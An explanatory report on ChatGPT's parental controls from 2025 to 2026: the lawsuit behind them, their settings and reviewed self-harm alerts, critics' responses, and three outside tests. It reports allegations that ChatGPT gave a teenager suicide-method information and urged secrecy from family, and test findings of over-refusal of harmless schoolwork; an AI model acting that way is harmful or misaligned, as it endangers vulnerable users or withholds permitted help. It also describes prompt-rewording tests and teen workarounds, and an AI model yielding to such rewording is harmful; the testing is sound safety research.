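# ChatGPT's parental controls: design, reception and tests, 2025 to 2026

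## Why OpenAI introduced the controls and how they worked at launch (August to September 2025)

OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT on September 29, 2025. A parent or guardian who links their account to that of a child aged 13 to 17 can limit some kinds of content, turn off features such as voice and image generation, and block use at chosen hours. OpenAI also notifies the parent when its staff judge that the child may be at serious risk of self-harm. The parent cannot read the child's conversations.

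Linking a parent's account with a teenager's is voluntary for both, and the teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time. Judging whether the controls work as OpenAI described them, and whether they make teenagers any safer when they do, requires knowing what OpenAI offered and why.

### The lawsuit and the promise of controls

OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over, a limit its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) two weeks before the controls launched. For much of the product's life, the company set a single standard of behavior for all users. It later added extra protections for users it knew were under 18, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Before the launch, parents had no settings of their own.

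On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at 16. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months treated it as his closest confidant. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods, encouraged him to hide his thoughts from his family, and kept the conversation going while OpenAI's systems tracked his decline. They also allege that parents could not see such conversations and had no reason to suspect danger.

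These are allegations, not findings. In February 2026, after a court coordinated multiple mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment on such cases. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company argued that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

The Raines asked for damages and an eight-part court order. Two parts relate directly to the later product, one requiring parental consent and parental controls for every user under 18, and the other requiring OpenAI to tell parents whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. They also asked for mandatory age verification, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

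OpenAI's release five weeks later only partly met these demands. OpenAI added parental controls but did not require parental consent, so a 15-year-old whose parents had never heard of the controls could keep using ChatGPT as before. Parents could receive alerts only if they had linked accounts.

The timing alone does not show how far the lawsuit caused the launch. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to speak earlier than planned, and that parental controls would come "soon". A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it set a one-month deadline and wrote that it had begun building tools for families earlier in the year. If that account is right, the project predated the suit and became more urgent in late August. OpenAI did not mention the suit in its announcements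 of September 2, 16 and 29, but reporters made the connection. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* presented the rollout as a response to pressure from families who blamed the company for deaths and other harm.

On September 2, OpenAI promised that parents would be able to link accounts with their teenager by email invitation, apply age-appropriate rules for ChatGPT's behavior, switch off features including memory and chat history, and be notified when OpenAI's system detected a teenager in "acute distress". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) added the option to set hours when a teenager could not use ChatGPT. Most of these controls arrived on time, but the settings OpenAI listed at launch did not include a switch for chat history.

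### Regulators and outside advisers

Government attention grew in September, when the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. The FTC (2025) ordered OpenAI and six other companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test for harm to children, limit minors' use, and inform parents of the risks. The agency used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so OpenAI had to answer questions but did not have to build anything, though a company that already offered parental controls would have more to report.

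The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, had more direct leverage because they hold special powers over nonprofits such as OpenAI and had spent months reviewing the company's plan to restructure its business. On September 5 they wrote to OpenAI that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Bonta's tone had softened by September 23. He had by then spoken with Altman, and he said in an interview for Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) that the company had been responsive.

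OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing parental controls* (2025), named both attorneys general among the policymakers who helped inform the company's approach. It also named Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that publishes age ratings of entertainment and technology for parents. How much the nonprofit contributed is unclear. A New York Times explainer, reprinted in The Star as *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls*, credited OpenAI and Common Sense Media with developing the controls together, a stronger claim than OpenAI made. In a statement OpenAI published with the launch, Robbie Torney, who directs the nonprofit's AI programs, called the controls "a good starting point" and said they work best alongside family rules and regular conversation.

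### Linking and unlinking accounts

Kelvin Chan (2025) explained in *One Tech Tip* for the Associated Press that the parent and the teenager each need a ChatGPT account. The parent opens the settings menu, selects "Parental controls" and sends the teenager an invitation by email or text message. A teenager can invite a parent in the same way. Once the other person accepts, the parent can manage the teenager's settings from their own account, and the teenager cannot change them.

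The link gives a parent no access to conversations, chat history or live activity. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, one adult can link with several teenagers, but each teenager can link with only one adult. OpenAI keeps the page up to date, and it still described the same basic arrangement in December 2026.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and the teenager doesn't need permission. If the teenager unlinks, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive safety notifications for that account. The notice doesn't restore the settings, though it may be enough to start a conversation at home.

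Teenagers could also avoid the controls without unlinking their accounts by using the basic version of ChatGPT without logging in, according to the New York Times explainer. Their parents would not be notified. OpenAI planned to address this with age prediction, a system for estimating from account signals whether a user is under 18, but the system did not exist at launch. Until it did, the company wrote, linking accounts would be the most effective way for parents to get a teenager into the version of ChatGPT meant for that age.

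### The settings and their defaults

| Setting | What it governs | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Extra limits on graphic content, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals | On |
| Quiet hours | Times when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT | Off |
| Voice mode | Spoken conversation with ChatGPT | On |
| Memory | ChatGPT's use of saved details from earlier conversations | On |
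| Image generation | Creating and editing images | On |
| Model training | OpenAI's use of the teenager's conversations to improve its models | On |

In September 2025, OpenAI explicitly stated one of these defaults, that limits on sensitive content apply automatically once a parent and teenager link their accounts. It described the other settings as ones a parent could set, remove or opt out of, which implies that the features stay available until the parent acts. A sample screen in the announcement showed image generation switched off, but removing it was one of the options listed for parents, so the sample family had probably chosen to do so. The December 2026 help page lists the defaults shown in the table, with the qualification that memory may start switched off in some regions.

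A parent who links accounts gets the content limits and safety notifications by default. Unless the parent changes the other settings, the teenager can still use ChatGPT at any hour, talk to it aloud and have it remember what they said, and OpenAI can still train its models on the conversations. A teenager might want voice and memory, while training on the conversations mainly benefits the company.

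Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth well-being, explained the content limits in an interview for Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls*, saying that teenagers aged 13 to 17 have weaker impulse control and are more sensitive about body image. That is why the limits cover viral challenges and beauty ideals as well as sex and violence. Parents can switch the limits off, and Jonas said the general aim was to let parents choose what is right for their family. OpenAI warned that people who deliberately try to get around the safeguards may succeed.

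On September 30, OpenAI extended the controls to Sora, its new video app. Parents could turn off feed personalization, decide whether their teenager could send and receive direct messages, and stop the feed from running continuously.

### From a message to an alert

The safety notification was the part of the controls closest to what the Raines had asked for. According to Platformer, no other chatbot maker had introduced anything like it.

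OpenAI's software scans a linked teenager's conversations for signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm. When it finds some, a small, specially trained team reviews the case. OpenAI's announcement did not identify the reviewers, but Platformer reported that they were full-time employees. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert, unless the parent has opted out.

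"Acute distress" is a narrower trigger than Altman had suggested on September 16, when he wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of any under-18 user with suicidal thoughts. It is also narrower than the reporting duty in the Raines' complaint. OpenAI did not define the term at launch, so its reviewers had to decide which conversations to alert parents about.

The alert told parents that there was a safety concern but did not include the teenager's words. Platformer reported that parents could then ask whether the child might pose a risk to others, whether the child had explored a particular method of self-harm, and when the conversations took place. They could not read the transcript. Jonas said the aim was to give parents enough information to act on while leaving the teenager some privacy. Platformer gave the example of a queer teenager whose distress comes partly from an unsupportive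 family, and for whom sending the family the exact words could make matters worse.

Altman had argued that conversations with AI deserve protection comparable to that of talks with a doctor or lawyer, and that adults should have wide freedom in how they use ChatGPT. For teenagers, he put safety ahead of both privacy and freedom. The notification follows that ranking but preserves some privacy. Although OpenAI's staff read the conversation, the parent learns only that something is wrong.

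In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave no maximum time between a worrying message and an alert. This is a serious gap in a system for emergencies, because human review takes time. Outside testers later measured the delay. The current help page gives a wait of "up to a few hours", but only for notifications to start working after accounts are linked. OpenAI also cautions there that notifications are not real-time monitoring.

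OpenAI's position on involving the police changed within three weeks. On August 26 the company was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy. By September 16 it was prepared to involve law enforcement in a rare emergency if it could not reach a parent, and Altman wrote that it would contact the authorities if harm was imminent. When the controls launched, OpenAI was still working out when and how it would do this and had not published a procedure.

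### Why a person reviews the flags

Sending every automatic flag straight to parents would have been faster, but the argument against it is mostly arithmetic. The figures below are illustrative because OpenAI has not published its detector's accuracy in these terms.

Take 1,000,000 linked teenagers, of whom 0.15% are at risk in a given week. That is 1,500 teenagers. Suppose the detector picks out 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

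- True flags: 90% of 1,500 = 1,350
- False flags: 1% of 998,500 = 9,985
- Share of flags that are true: 1,350 ÷ 11,335 = about 12%

So a detector that sounds accurate would send about seven false alarms for each correct alert, because teenagers who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one. Even a small error rate in the larger group would produce more alerts than a high success rate in the smaller one. If the errors fell at random from week to week, about four families in ten would receive at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on certain teenagers, such as those who write dark fiction, and their parents might soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

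If reviewers dismissed 95% of the false flags and confirmed 90% of the true ones, again an assumption, OpenAI would send about 1,714 alerts, of which 1,215, or 71%, would be correct. Review would improve accuracy, but alerts would arrive later and reach the parents of 81% of the teenagers at risk instead of 90%. The detector would miss 150 of these teenagers, whom the reviewers would never see, and the reviewers would wrongly dismiss another 135.

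OpenAI described the same trade-off in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published four weeks after the launch. It explained that a system must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of rare dangerous conversations. It compared this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. At launch, OpenAI had already accepted that some alerts would be mistaken even after review, because it considered a false alarm better than silence.

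OpenAI estimated in the October post that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The post is also the best available check on that figure. Of the 700 million weekly users that the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported in August, 0.15% would be roughly a million people a week.

OpenAI's estimate matches the illustration exactly, but this supports less than it seems to. The estimate covers all users, including adults, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for teenagers. It also counts people whose conversations contain explicit signs, rather than people in danger, so it may miss a teenager who only hints at a plan. OpenAI said this initial estimate could change materially because such conversations are hard to detect.

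The case for review holds even if the true rate among linked teenagers is not exactly 0.15%. If the rate were twice as high, about 21% of the automatic flags would be correct, and if it were half as high, about 6% would be. The detector's error rate matters more. If it wrongly flagged one teenager in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, more than half of its flags would be correct even at 0.15%, and the case for making a family wait for a reviewer would be much weaker.

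## How advocates, privacy critics, parents and teenagers responded (autumn 2025)

Child-safety advocates mostly encouraged parents to use the controls but doubted that they were enough. They complained mainly that the controls do nothing until a family finds them, sets them up and gets the teenager to agree.

### The burden on parents

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who had called the controls a good starting point in OpenAI's announcement, warned in Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* that "savvy teens can easily bypass parental controls". A teenager could use ChatGPT while logged out, open a second account with another email address, or word a prompt so that the chatbot ignores its restrictions.

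Torney also doubted that content limits would prevent the conversations that worried him most. He argued that chatbots keep people engaged by being helpful and validating, so one might encourage a teenager who asks for a 900-calorie diet or who has a distorted view of reality. He suggested that OpenAI could block younger users from emotional-support conversations altogether.

Stephen Balkam, founder of the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit whose members include many of the leading internet companies, described OpenAI's response to public pressure as "a kind of retrofitting". He wanted technology companies to take more responsibility, but also asked for more protective policies and more vigilance from parents.

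Emily Cherkin, a Seattle parent of two teenagers who campaigns for more deliberate use of technology in classrooms, objected to the whole approach, arguing that OpenAI should have built a safer product. "Any illusion of control still puts the burden on parents," she told Consumer Reports, because parents have to set, block or opt out of things. Platformer made a similar point about the industry, comparing the work of managing settings across Meta, Snap, TikTok and now ChatGPT to a part-time job.

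Before the launch, Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls* (2025), a parenting-advice post about OpenAI's early September announcement, described some parents' "relief and resentment" at yet another set of controls. The post cited a FOSI survey in which almost half of parents were not using the parental controls available on other digital media. FOSI had not asked why, but parents had told Spark & Stitch that they found the differences between platforms confusing and exhausting. Spark & Stitch also knew of no evidence that turning on parental controls reduces online risk by itself.

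If take-up of ChatGPT's controls were similar, about half of parents would never receive an alert, however well OpenAI's detector worked.

Alex Ambrose, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research organization, defended the controls. In TechNewsWorld's *OpenAI Adds Parental Oversight Tools for Teens Using ChatGPT*, she argued that parents benefit when they can choose the options that suit their family, and that even those with the time and skill to monitor a child need tools that make it easier. But she pointed out that some children have parents who are unwilling or unable to look out for them online.

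The main disagreement was about teenagers whose parents never link an account. The controls would be a useful extra if ChatGPT already protected those teenagers well by default. Otherwise, the children with the least attentive parents would also have the weakest safeguards. OpenAI proposed to solve this with age prediction, which was not ready when the controls launched.

Other critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Lisa Strohman, who founded an organization that teaches responsible technology use, told TechNewsWorld that the controls were "better than nothing" but looked like risk mitigation after recent tragedies. Peter Swimm, an AI ethicist, called them "woefully inadequate" and said OpenAI had introduced them only to shield itself from lawsuits. Even if Swimm was right about the motive, controls built to limit liability can still protect children.

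### The Raine family's lawyer and suicide-prevention specialists

Jay Edelson, the Raine family's lawyer, dismissed OpenAI's plans on September 2, four weeks before parents could use any of the controls. He called the announcement "vague promises to do better" and an attempt to change the subject, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI And Meta Say They’re Fixing AI Chatbots to Better Respond* (2025). He said Altman should either state unequivocally that ChatGPT was safe or take it off the market immediately.

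OpenAI delivered most of what it had promised on time, which partly answered the charge that it had been vague. Edelson's larger demand concerned how ChatGPT treats every user, including teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's, so parental controls could not meet it.

Parents suing another chatbot company, Character Technologies, also blamed the product itself. They testified at a Senate hearing on September 16, hours after OpenAI pledged new safeguards for teenagers (Fortune, 2025). Megan Garcia, who had sued over her son's death, told senators that the company wanted its chatbot to seem human, win her son's trust and keep children "endlessly engaged". ChatGPT's quiet hours can limit how long a teenager uses it, and its content limits cover romantic roleplay, but at launch parents had no setting for how agreeable the chatbot was.

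Suicide-prevention specialists focused on what a chatbot should do during a crisis. The Jed Foundation, a nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, published an *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*. It asked all AI companies to build chatbots that withhold information about lethal methods, never coach a young person to keep secrets, and tighten their limits as the user becomes more vulnerable. It also recommended late-night limits, which ChatGPT's quiet hours provide only if a parent sets them.

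Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist, gave similar advice in an interview for Psychiatric Times (2025) that November. She said a chatbot should first work out whether someone plans to act that day or has thoughts that come and go. In an acute crisis, she said, it should offer to connect the person to the US crisis line 988, help them through the next ten minutes, and keep reminding them that it is a machine.

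These proposals would help the teenager during the conversation, even if their parents had never heard of the controls. OpenAI's alert reaches a parent later, after a reviewer has read the flagged messages, and only if the parent has linked an account. The two approaches can work together, and ChatGPT already directed distressed users to helplines.

### Staff access, unsafe homes and fear of alerts

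Human review reduces false alarms, but it also reduces privacy, because OpenAI employees read what a teenager may have told nobody else. In the illustration above, most of the teenagers whose conversations reached reviewers were not at risk, so they would lose some privacy without benefiting.

Two AI researchers at Northeastern University questioned the alerts before the launch. Cansu Canca raised privacy concerns, and Annika Schoene doubted that the system could detect distress. A less accurate detector would also worsen the privacy problem by sending more harmless conversations to reviewers.

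Withholding the transcript from parents does not limit access by OpenAI's own staff, but it can help protect a teenager whose parent could use the conversation against them. Platformer gave the example of a queer teenager with an unsupportive family.

Even without a transcript, an alert could put such a teenager at risk. A hostile parent who learns that something is wrong can question the child, search their phone or ask OpenAI for more details. The teenager can refuse to link accounts, but refusing can be hard when a parent controls the phone and the household. If the teenager unlinks later, OpenAI notifies the parent. Platformer's case was hypothetical, and Ambrose's remark about unwilling parents was general, so they give reason to expect harm in some homes but are not evidence that alerts have caused it.

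A FOSI survey suggests that the problem could affect a significant number of teenagers. For *Generative AI in Uncertain Times*, Powers-O'Brien and Rochman (2025) surveyed 1,000 US users of generative AI aged 15 to 18 in July and August 2025, before OpenAI released the controls. Among LGBTQ+ respondents, 53% had talked about their feelings with a chatbot, compared with 35% of other respondents. LGBTQ+ respondents were also more likely to name privacy and data protection as their biggest concern about the technology (14% compared with 8%). FOSI did not ask whether they felt safe at home, but the results suggest that LGBTQ+ teenagers, some of whom may have more to fear from an alert to their parents, are more likely than their peers to confide in chatbots.

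OpenAI argued that some false alarms were acceptable because an alert gives a parent the chance to step in, The Star reported. That argument is persuasive when the parent is supportive and the danger is immediate, but weaker when the parent is part of the problem. At launch, OpenAI had no other adult to notify. The Jed Foundation wrote more broadly of connecting young people to "trusted adults", and wanted alerts in schools to bring in counselors rather than lead to discipline.

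Alerts could also discourage teenagers from confiding in ChatGPT at all, even about suicidal thoughts, because they know they are monitored. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, saw an advantage in that awareness, telling TechNewsWorld that children who know about monitoring "are less likely to stray into trouble". Both his view and the fear that alerts will silence teenagers are predictions.

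In the earlier illustration, alerts with review reach the parents of 81 out of every 100 linked teenagers at risk. If 20 of those 100 stopped confiding in ChatGPT because of the alerts, the number would fall to about 65. That is still far better than no alerts if the only goal is to inform parents. But the 20 who kept quiet would be worse off, because they would also miss any encouragement from ChatGPT to contact a helpline.

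Frightening a teenager away from a chatbot does harm if the chatbot is supportive, but the teenager may be better off if it behaves as the Raines describe. They allege that talking to ChatGPT drew their son away from his family and toward suicide. In FOSI's focus groups, held in May 2025 with 18 teenagers, some participants said they had no access to mental health care or felt like a burden to friends and family. One 16-year-old said she treated AI as a therapist because she had none.

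Flat refusals, like alerts, could drive a teenager away. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), Vaishnavi J warned that a teenager can feel dismissed when a chatbot flatly refuses to discuss a subject, and may look for comfort somewhere riskier online. J, a former head of youth policy at Meta who now advises companies on youth safety, preferred a warm response that steers the teenager toward other people.

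### How much parents should see

Some parents would want more information than the controls provide. Swimm, who has an 11-year-old daughter, told TechNewsWorld that he doesn't let her use AI without supervision. She is too young for ChatGPT under OpenAI's rules, but parents who wanted to supervise a 13-year-old as closely would have only restrictions and an emergency alert, and couldn't see what their child was discussing.

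Giving parents full transcripts would let attentive ones notice trouble that OpenAI's detector missed. It would also show abusive parents everything their teenager had written, and give all teenagers a stronger reason to use another chatbot or an account their parents don't know about. OpenAI can't tell which parents are supportive, and it chose a single compromise for all families.

J disputed that safety and privacy must always conflict. She pointed to ways of checking age that expose less personal information, such as estimating it on the user's device or using cryptographic proofs. But these methods don't settle what to tell a parent about a child in danger, because an alert has to reveal something to be useful.

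### Teenagers' views and the adult users' protest

FOSI's survey indicates how teenagers were using AI before the launch, but not what they thought of the controls, because FOSI didn't ask about linked accounts, alerts or quiet hours in ChatGPT. The sample also left out 13- and 14-year-olds and included 18-year-olds, whom the controls don't cover.

The controls rely on parents to choose the settings, but many respondents' parents had played little part in guiding their use of generative AI. Some 57% of respondents said their parents had no rules about it, 30% said their parents had rules, and the rest weren't sure. Only 8% considered parents or caregivers most responsible for teaching them about the technology, while 28% named themselves.

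Powers-O’Brien and Rochman reported that 60% of the teenagers felt safe using generative AI and 12% felt unsafe, although 42% of the whole sample had discussed their feelings with a chatbot. They also reported that 54% thought young people should be involved in designing these tools, but this does not show whether the teenagers supported or opposed parental controls.

The loudest protest at the time of the launch came from adults. OpenAI had introduced what The Decoder called a "safety router", which sends emotionally charged messages to stricter models without telling the user. Some adult users objected that this was paternalistic and opaque. Beebom combined the launch and the protest in one headline, *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back*. GPT-4o is one of ChatGPT's models.

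The router and the parental controls are separate features. A parent can change settings only after the teenager agrees to link accounts, whereas adults had no say in the rerouting and got no notice of it. Their anger was about how OpenAI treated adults, and it does not show what teenagers thought about parental controls.

### Common Sense Media's relationship with OpenAI

Common Sense Media evaluated the controls and, according to Consumer Reports, also advised OpenAI on their development. It therefore had inside knowledge and some reason to praise them. This makes Torney's warnings about easy workarounds stronger evidence than his praise in OpenAI's announcement.

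In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had been backing competing California ballot initiatives on children's AI safety, agreed to support a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Common Sense Media, 2026). The measure would require AI companies to check users' ages, offer parental controls, alert parents to signs of self-harm and submit to independent safety audits. It would make features that OpenAI had introduced voluntarily a legal requirement for the industry. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, said his organization had written the measure, and he welcomed OpenAI's "full support".

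Other advocates distrusted the alliance. In March, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) joined a coalition of child-safety and technology-policy groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The groups argued that its protections were too narrow, that it would limit families' ability to sue, and that companies responsible for harm should not write the rules. EPIC described the measure as OpenAI's own initiative, though Steyer gave a different account of who wrote it.

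Common Sense Media continued to criticize OpenAI despite their partnership. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for users aged 13 to 17. The nonprofit responded with *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, which listed unanswered questions, cited the group's earlier "High Risk" rating of ChatGPT and argued that parental controls do not help most families.

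## What the first independent tests found (October 2025 to January 2026)

Three outside groups tested the controls in the months after the launch. Common Sense Media, which had also advised OpenAI on them, published an assessment in October 2025. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) ran a product test in November, and a team led from the University of Texas at Austin published an experiment in January 2026. All three used test accounts and involved no real teenagers, so they could observe what ChatGPT did but not whether the controls made any child safer.

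Such tests technically break OpenAI's rules. In written answers to US senators, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* (2025), Torney pointed out that the company's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. A company could close a tester's account during a test, though Torney also listed OpenAI among the companies that cooperate most with his organization.

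He wanted AI companies to publish how often their safety systems miss dangerous material and how often they flag harmless material. Without such figures for ChatGPT's alerts, testers had to send worrying messages from a teenager's account and check the parent's inbox for alerts. Tests on a handful of accounts can show that alerts fail, but they can't measure how often this happens across all linked families.

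### Late and missing alerts

On October 23, less than four weeks after the launch, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers. Torney had told a Senate hearing that the nonprofit tests chatbots using accounts modeled on teenagers' accounts (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). Common Sense Media says its ratings combine how likely a harm is with how serious it would be, so a product can get a bad rating for a serious harm that rarely happens.

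The testers found that OpenAI had improved ChatGPT by adding the parental controls, making its answers more sensitive to age and getting better at detecting mental-health crises. But alerts about suicide or self-harm "frequently arrived over 24 hours later", which Common Sense Media considered too late in a real crisis.

Torney gave more detail the following August in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The testers had sent messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. Alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours, and some that the testers expected never came. (Engadget dated this testing to November, although the nonprofit had already reported the delays in October.)

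Common Sense Media's test is the most direct evidence on whether OpenAI delivered what it had promised. The messages were explicit, so the difficulty of spotting hints does not excuse the misses. The delays probably came from human review, since software can scan a message in seconds, but nobody outside OpenAI could check. Common Sense Media's announcement gave no number of accounts, messages or alerts, so "frequently" could mean three late alerts out of five or thirty out of fifty.

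In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025), the nonprofit Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists rated using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for such support an unacceptable risk to teenagers. They did not test parental alerts.

Alerts could also arrive quickly. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) described one that came after 4 minutes and another after 12 in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*. They found that alerts typically came soon after a session, with some variation from day to day. OpenAI may have sped up its process after the first test, or its reviewers may have been quicker at some hours than others. The dates of the sessions might have helped explain the difference, but Ersoz and colleagues did not publish them.

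### Which conversations triggered an alert

Ersoz and colleagues ran the most systematic of the three tests. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write opening prompts in the voice of a child or teenager. The prompts covered seven categories: physical harm, pornography, privacy violations, health advice, fraud, hate speech and malware. Software then sent each prompt to OpenAI's model and kept rewording it, for instance as homework or a story, until the model gave an inappropriate answer or 15 attempts had failed.

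Testers then typed selected prompts into the regular ChatGPT website from a child's test account, with parental controls on, and monitored the linked parent's email. ChatGPT 5 graded the answers. Human reviewers checked every answer it had marked as inappropriate and a tenth of the rest.

The researchers used four measures:

- **Notification rate:** the share of sessions that led to an alert to the parent.
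- **Leak-through rate:** the share of sessions in which ChatGPT gave an inappropriate answer.
- **Overblocking rate:** the share of harmless, educational prompts near a sensitive topic that ChatGPT refused or heavily restricted.
- **Visible intervention rate:** the share of sessions in which the child saw a warning or a safer version of the answer.

| Category | Alerts to the parent | Inappropriate answers | Warnings the child saw |
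|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Intermittent, but the most of any category | Almost none | Frequent |
| Pornography | Intermittent | Few | Frequent |
| Health advice | Intermittent | Few | Occasional |
| Privacy violations, fraud, hate speech, malware | None | Almost none | Uncommon |

Ersoz and colleagues did not state how many sessions they ran in each category, so the results of zero alerts are hard to interpret. If they got no alerts in 10 sessions about fraud, the true alert rate could still be about one in four. If they got none in 100 sessions, the rate would be unlikely to exceed 3%.

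At launch, OpenAI had promised alerts only when a teenager might be at risk of self-harm, so the lack of alerts about fraud or malware was not a malfunction, even if the true alert rate was zero. Ersoz and colleagues argue that the alerts should cover more, because parents who rely on them may feel safer than they should.

In one of their examples, which supports the argument, a persona aged 10 to 12 asked how to find out where an online bully lived, and ChatGPT refused. When the persona changed the request to one about a friend's surprise birthday party, ChatGPT gave some guidance on public records but stopped short of helping to locate the person. The parent received no alert, though many parents would want to know about the bullying.

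However, each new alert category would expose more private conversations to OpenAI's staff and produce more false alarms. ChatGPT gave almost no inappropriate answers in the four categories that triggered no alerts, so many new alerts would concern requests it had already handled safely. An alert seems more justified when a teenager may be the target of a scam than when a teenager is curious about malware. Ersoz and colleagues suggest letting parents choose the categories and sending them short summaries that protect the child's privacy.

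Some alerts covered subjects that OpenAI had not mentioned when it launched the feature. The alert that took 4 minutes to arrive followed a question about making a big firecracker for a science project, supposedly under a father's supervision. OpenAI at some point extended the alerts to violent activity, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), but that would not explain the alerts about pornography. Parents could not have predicted from OpenAI's launch announcement which conversations would trigger an alert.

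Ersoz and colleagues also had no separate category for self-harm and did not report how much of their "physical harm" category involved it. Their results therefore leave out the most important number, which is how often a suicidal message leads to an alert.

### Inappropriate answers and blocked schoolwork

ChatGPT's inappropriate answers were mostly mild. Some were suggestive without explicit terms, and others gave medical information unsuitable for minors without a disclaimer. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, did worse on the same kinds of prompts, producing some mild sexual content and occasional fragments of dangerous health advice. The newer model's better result is fairly convincing because the researchers had refined their prompts against it, which should have made it more likely to fail.

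The parental controls' contribution to that improvement is unknown. Ersoz and colleagues wrote in their introduction that they would compare ChatGPT with the controls on and off, but reported no results with the controls off. A teenager whose account was not linked might have received the same answers.

ChatGPT also blocked harmless questions. It refused to help with anatomy homework, to assist with historical analysis that quoted slurs, and to explain how to avoid being hacked. Sensitive keywords caused the most refusals, even when the purpose was plainly educational. OpenAI did not tell parents about these refusals, so they had no way of knowing that the settings might need adjusting. Refusals also give teenagers with assignments due a reason to try another chatbot.

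Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT did well in brief exchanges, but its safeguards weakened in long conversations, especially when a teenager built elaborate scenarios or tried out different personas. Short tests can easily miss this weakness. ChatGPT also kept conversations going, often by ending an answer with an offer to do something else. In the Texas experiment, the AI judge considered only each answer and the two turns before it. The researchers left longer conversations to future work, so their low leak-through rates may not hold for a teenager who has been chatting for hours.

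The experiment has other limitations. No child-development specialist checked the machine-written prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that real children misspell words, repeat themselves and drift off topic. ChatGPT 5 might miss the same problems as the product it was grading. Two of the three published examples involve children aged 10 to 12, who are too young to use ChatGPT under OpenAI's rules.

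### Delayed settings, age checks and purchases

FOSI's test covered parts of the product that the other two mostly did not. Lyonne Zhu, a technology-policy fellow at FOSI, tested the controls with a simulated teen account. In Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, FOSI reported that some safeguards worked as intended but that others had significant gaps. Its public summary lists four of the gaps, which involve age checks, slow enforcement, exposure to risky content and purchases made inside a chat. The summary does not identify the safeguards that worked or give the length of the enforcement delays.

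Slow enforcement matters most when a parent is reacting to something. A parent who discovers at midnight that a child is still talking to ChatGPT, and sets quiet hours, will expect the conversation to stop. OpenAI had not fully fixed this by 2026. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, which dates Zhu's test to November 2025, notes that OpenAI still warned in its documentation of delays before changes to the controls take effect.

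The controls' failure to cover purchases looks more like an omission than a fault, since none of the settings OpenAI listed at launch dealt with them. Zhu's finding on risky content is consistent with the occasional inappropriate answers in the Texas experiment, but a test with one simulated teenager cannot show how common such answers are.

Parents had even less control over Sora, OpenAI's video app, which Common Sense Media rated an "Unacceptable Risk" in October. They could not see what their child was making or who had permission to use the child's face and voice in videos, and they got no alerts about worrying material.

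### Ways around the controls

OpenAI applies a parent's settings to an account, not to a person or a device. The controls therefore work only if the teenager accepts the link and then uses the linked account each time.

OpenAI tells the parent when a teenager unlinks their account, so a teenager who wants to hide their use has more reason to try the other workarounds that Consumer Reports described, which are opening a second account or using ChatGPT signed out. In both cases the original link stays in place and the parent gets no notice. Parents also cannot see activity on the linked account, so they cannot tell whether the teenager still uses it.

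If the teenager's new account has a truthful birth date, OpenAI can still apply its general protections for minors, but not the parent's quiet hours or alerts. If the teenager claims to be an adult, the account also loses the general protections unless OpenAI detects the lie.

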